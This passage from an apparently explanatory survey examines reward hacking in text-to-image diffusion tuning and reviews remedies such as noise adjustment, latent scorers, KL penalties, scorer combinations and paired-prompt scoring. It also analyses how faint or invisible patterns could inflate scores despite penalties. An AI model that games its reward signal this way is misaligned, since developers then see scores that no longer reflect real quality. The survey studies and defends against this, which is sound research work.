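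They attribute this to untypical noise. A random noise vector with n values almost always has a length close to √n. For the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's latent, that is 128, give or take about 1. A vector of zeros has a higher probability density than any other, but random sampling practically never produces anything close to it. The generator has only learned to denoise typical noise, so a search that moves to untypical noise can make it produce pictures unlike its usual ones.

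Their remedy penalises untypical noise. It cuts z into m short pieces zᵢ and computes

M₁ = ‖ (1/m) Σ zᵢ ‖ and M₂ = ‖ (1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I ‖

For real random noise, both numbers are close to zero. M₁ grows if the pieces have a non-zero average, and M₂ grows if their values are too large, too small or correlated. The penalty depends on how improbable M₁ and M₂ are, averaged over random shufflings of z, so that a regularity in the order of the values can't easily escape the penalty.

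The penalty made the pictures match their prompts better throughout the search and slowed the search only slightly. Stopping the unpenalised search early didn't fully replace the penalty, which did more than hold the score down. In the published examples, animals from the two searches had almost the same brightness score, but those from the unpenalised search had changed colour more often.

The penalty had a smaller effect with preference scorers. When Tang and colleagues optimised the LAION aesthetic score, the penalty kept the HPSv2 score and PickScore from falling. After ten minutes of searching per picture, the average aesthetic score had risen from 5.4 to 10.7, so the noise can remain typical while the score goes beyond any rating annotators gave. Tang and colleagues didn't ask people to rate these pictures.

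They also mention another kind of reward hacking, in which a poorly trained scorer gives high scores to pictures that are barely distinguishable from the original generator's. An invisible pattern would fit this description, but they exclude that kind and study only pictures the original generator would not have made. Keeping the noise typical wouldn't necessarily prevent an invisible pattern, because typical noise could still produce a picture with one.

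A search over noise can also shift faces, as happened when researchers applied ReNO to the prompt for an unattractive face.

### Training a network to adjust the noise

Searching takes minutes for each picture. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, instead trained a network f once to predict a helpful change to the starting noise. The generator g stays frozen, and training minimises

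½‖f(z)‖² − r( g( z + f(z) ) )

The squared term approximates the KL divergence between the adjusted noise and ordinary noise. That divergence also limits how far the pictures can drift. Passing two distributions through the same function can't increase the KL divergence between them, so

KL( new pictures ‖ original pictures ) ≤ KL( adjusted noise ‖ ordinary noise )

The approximation is good only if f changes slowly as z changes, which training encourages but doesn't enforce.

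Eyring and colleagues compared this with direct LoRA tuning of SANA-Sprint, a generator that needs only one to four steps. Both methods trained with one-step pictures and the same reward, a weighted sum of ImageReward, HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore. The table gives the GenEval scores.

| Sampling steps | Original | Direct tuning | Adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
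| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Direct tuning made the generator worse, and the harm grew with more steps, while adjusting the noise helped at every setting. Eyring and colleagues report that direct tuning produced drastic artifacts, which they say contributed much of the gain in score. The artifacts in their published examples are visible, so this is evidence about visible exploitation.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of freezing the generator, because only the noise method had a penalty for drifting. Eyring and colleagues explain that the equivalent penalty for direct tuning is impractical to compute for generators with so few steps. A simpler penalty on changes to the pictures might still have helped.

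A simpler experiment shows the same contrast more clearly. It rewarded redness, scored as each pixel's red value minus the average of its green and blue values. At the learning rate used for the noise network, direct tuning soon produced pure red images. Even at a tenth of that rate, it reduced image quality, as measured by ImageReward, much more than the noise method did. A frozen generator can turn a parrot red, but it has probably never learned to produce a solid red image from a prompt for a parrot.

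Adjusting the noise also made pictures for the same prompt slightly more alike. Their average similarity, measured with the image encoder DINOv2 on 50 pictures for each of 553 prompts, rose from 0.780 to 0.825.

### Scorers that read latents

A scorer can also work on the latent, before the decoder turns it into pixels. Li and colleagues' latent scorer removed the visible noise that had appeared when they trained directly on ImageReward. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a more general latent scorer, DiNa-LRM, from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons of pictures.

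DiNa-LRM learns from noisy latents. During training, it sees both pictures in a comparison with the same random noise added, and it treats the human choice as less certain when there is more noise. The probability that people prefer the picture with score r⁺ to the one with score r⁻ is

Φ( (r⁺ − r⁻) / √(2(2σ² + 0.01)) )

where σ is the noise level and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0.5 between the scores implies a 73% preference at a noise level of 0.4, but near certainty with no noise. When it scores a finished picture, DiNa-LRM again mixes the latent with noise, normally 60% latent and 40% noise.

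This should make faint patterns less useful, because the noise would hide many of them but leave a large object or a colour cast easy to detect. Liu and colleagues didn't test this by attacking the scorer, though. They warn that scoring latents may give too little weight to some pixel-level artifacts, which training could then amplify.

Tuning a generator on DiNa-LRM with ReFL for 150 steps raised the held-out PickScore along with the training score. In a longer run with a fast version of Flow-GRPO, a score-only method, PickScore rose at first, then levelled off or fell. By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and its pictures were drifting towards animation when the prompt didn't ask for realism.

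Reading latents therefore doesn't remove a scorer's preferences for visible styles. But the longer run is a poor test for pixel patterns because it used no scorer gradient and trained only the first three denoising steps, which mostly determine content and layout.

### How far does a KL penalty help?

If the score is the only objective, the generator loses variety even with a perfect scorer. Jena and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the average score for a prompt is highest when the generator makes only the top-scoring picture. If several pictures tie, any mixture of them scores equally well, so the generator gains nothing by making more than one. Real training usually stops well before this point, so the proof describes the direction of training more than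 its outcome.

A KL penalty with weight β changes the best possible outcome to

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β )

where p₀(x) is the probability that the original generator makes picture x for that prompt. Suppose two pictures were equally likely at first, and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, it becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.2, it becomes about 148 times as likely, and as β approaches zero, the other picture disappears. The penalty preserves variety, but it can't tell whether the extra point reflects better drawing or louder colour.

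This may explain a finding by Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. A KL penalty slowed the rise in score, but runs with and without it looked similarly hacked at comparable scores. They conclude that the penalty mostly delays the hacking. They compared the pictures by eye and give no measurements for this finding.

In *Flow-GRPO*'s run on GenEval, by contrast, the KL penalty preserved image quality without lowering accuracy. This may be because GenEval accuracy can't exceed 100%. A generator near that limit gains little reward from drifting further, so the penalty stops the drift. A preference scorer has no such practical limit, so the generator can keep gaining points by exaggerating further, and those gains offset the penalty.

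Invisible patterns pose a harder problem for KL penalties. Suppose a pattern of strength s raises the score by as, as a linear scorer would allow, and costs βbs² in penalty. The net gain is largest at

s = a / (2βb)

which is never zero. Doubling β halves the pattern's strength but doesn't eliminate it. The cost also falls faster than the benefit as a pattern gets weaker. A pattern a tenth as strong brings a tenth of the gain for a hundredth of the penalty. A KL penalty may therefore suppress large visible changes while leaving room for faint ones, although no published study seems to have checked this in a tuned generator.

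A KL penalty also discourages useful changes, because it keeps the generator close to the original, which is rarely optimal. To address this, *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) penalises only pictures whose scores seem uncertain. It also updates the reference generator from time to time, so that the penalty doesn't pull towards an outdated version. Good pictures that differ from the rest receive extra reward. Kim and Sim object that such methods often need additional modules or losses.

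A selective penalty depends on identifying which scores are unreliable. Disagreement between scorers can reveal a quirk in one of them, but not a bias they all share, such as scoring glossy skin too highly.

### Early stopping and LoRA scaling

For DRaFT, Clark and colleagues also considered two simpler ways to limit a generator's drift. *Early stopping* ends training before the pictures deteriorate. *LoRA scaling* lets training finish and then multiplies the learned correction by a number s between 0 and 1. A developer can make pictures at several values of s and choose among them without further training, whereas changing the KL penalty requires a new training run.

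Neither method separates good changes from bad ones. If the correction is small enough for its effects to be roughly linear, halving s halves the unwanted gloss, the useful detail and any hidden pattern. The pattern would then be even harder to see, and with a linear scorer its contribution to the score would also halve. Early stopping can be more selective, but only if the useful changes appear before the unwanted ones.

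Both also need a good way to choose the stopping point or the value of s. People should help make that choice, since a held-out scorer may share the training scorer's bias.

A smaller LoRA isn't necessarily safer. Eyring and colleagues repeated their direct tuning of the one-step generator with LoRAs of different rank, which sets how many independent directions the LoRA matrices can change. The GenEval score was 0.67 at rank 128 and 0.68 at rank 64, but fell to 0.65 at rank 16 and 0.59 at rank 8. A generator that can change less may have only crude ways to raise the score it is tuned on.

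### Combining scorers

Training on several scorers at once should weaken patterns that exploit only one of them. Suppose k linear scorers have unrelated weights of the same typical size. Averaging them shrinks the weights to about 1/√k of that size, because positive and negative values partly cancel. A pattern made for the average can then raise the average score by only 1/√k as much as a pattern made for one scorer can raise that scorer's score. Using four such scorers would halve the possible gain. Averaging would not reduce the gain from an improvement that all four scorers reward equally, such as giving a face the right number of eyes.

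Common scorers are related to one another. Eyring and colleagues' direct tuning produced visible artifacts even though its reward combined four of them, three of which share a CLIP backbone. When Kim and Sim tuned with ReFL, adding the LAION aesthetic predictor to HPSv2 and PickScore barely changed the held-out ImageReward score, which was 1.197 with two scorers and 1.198 with three.

A second scorer helps more when it measures something the first one ignores. Liang and colleagues tuned one generator on GenEval alone, and it drew the requested objects but simplified or omitted the background. Adding HPSv2.1 as a second reward made the scenes richer and kept the objects. Hacking came later and was less severe, but it could still dominate in a long enough run, so they also recommend early stopping.

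Weaker optimisation may explain part of this. In a separate experiment, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with Liang and colleagues' method scored 0.976 on GenEval when GenEval was the only reward and 0.924 when CLIP and HPSv2.1 were added. Its HPSv2.1 score was 0.364 when HPSv2.1 was the only reward and 0.313 in the combined run. Each reward had less influence on the combined run, so some faults may have been milder simply because the generator changed less in response to each one.

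Adding CLIP or ArtifactReward to HPSv2.1 in score-only tuning brought similar trade-offs. CLIP covered the match to the prompt and ArtifactReward covered realism, both of which HPSv2.1 tends to give too little weight to.

Some oversaturation comes from classifier-free guidance rather than the scorer. Most generators use guidance to match the prompt more closely. It works by exaggerating the difference between the denoiser's outputs with and without the prompt. Liang and colleagues turned it off during training, which gave the steadiest training and the highest final score in their comparison. A developer who sees saturated colours should check the guidance setting before attributing them to the scorer.

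### Scoring a picture against two prompts

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory* (2025) changes what the scorer rewards without retraining it. Its method, SRPO (semantic relative preference optimisation), scores each picture twice. One version of the prompt includes words for a quality the developer wants, and the other includes words for a quality to avoid. Training maximises the difference. With a CLIP-based scorer, whose score is proportional to the similarity t·e between the embeddings of the prompt and the picture, the reward becomes

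t₁·e − t₂·e = (t₁ − t₂)·e

Suppose t₁ adds "realistic photo" to a prompt and t₂ adds "glossy render". Whatever the two embeddings have in common cancels, so if the scorer gives purple light the same bonus under both prompts, purple light adds nothing to the reward. Only the difference between a realistic photo and a glossy render affects it.

Subtracting the second score acts on one plausible cause of style shifts, the part that all prompt embeddings share. It removes most of the incentive to move every picture in that direction.

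People rated the realism and aesthetics of FLUX.1-dev's pictures more than three times as highly after tuning with SRPO. Direct-Align, the same team's method for training at early noise levels, slightly reduced the share of "excellent" realism ratings when used with the ordinary HPSv2.1 score. SRPO's paired prompts therefore probably account for most of the improvement. The team was evaluating its own method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

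SRPO replaces an accidental style shift with a chosen one. A generator tuned towards realistic photographs may get worse at watercolours unless training also includes watercolour prompts. The method also seems to depend on the scorer interpreting the added words correctly, since adding "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like artifacts.

The subtraction doesn't rule out invisible patterns. A pattern that turns e towards the shared part of t₁ and t₂ no longer raises the score, but one that turns e towards t₁ − t₂ still does. The linear argument applies to that direction like any other, so a generator could in principle score higher for "realistic photo" without its images looking more realistic. Viewers did see more realism after SRPO, so hidden patterns can't explain the whole effect.

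### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

In the table, "untested" means no published study seems to have measured the effect separately in a tuned generator's pictures. For example, compressing pictures before scoring worked well, but the evidence comes from attacked photographs rather than tuned generators.

| Remedy | Invisible patterns | Visible noise | Style shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing the scorer | Untested | Fewer artifacts, judged by eye (Kim and Sim) | Untested |
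| Compressing pictures before scoring | Untested | Untested | Untested, but little effect likely |
| Changing only the noise | Untested | Fewer artifacts than direct tuning (Eyring and colleagues) | Still possible: colours (Tang and colleagues) and faces (ReNO) can change |
| Scoring latents | Untested | Removed the noise from ImageReward tuning (Li and colleagues) | Drift towards animation remained (Liu and colleagues) |
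| KL penalty | Untested, but faint patterns cost little | Noise appeared in a run without it (Dai and colleagues) | Mostly delayed (Liang and colleagues) |
| Selective penalty (*GARDO*) | Untested | Untested | Designed to preserve variety |
| Early stopping or LoRA scaling | Untested | Limits it along with useful changes | Limits them along with useful changes |
| Combining scorers | Untested | Artifacts remained with four scorers (Eyring and colleagues) | Less oily pictures (Xue and colleagues) |
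| ArtifactReward | Untested | Untested | Less exaggerated colour (Hong and colleagues) |
| Paired prompts (SRPO) | Untested | Untested | Much better realism ratings (*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory*) |
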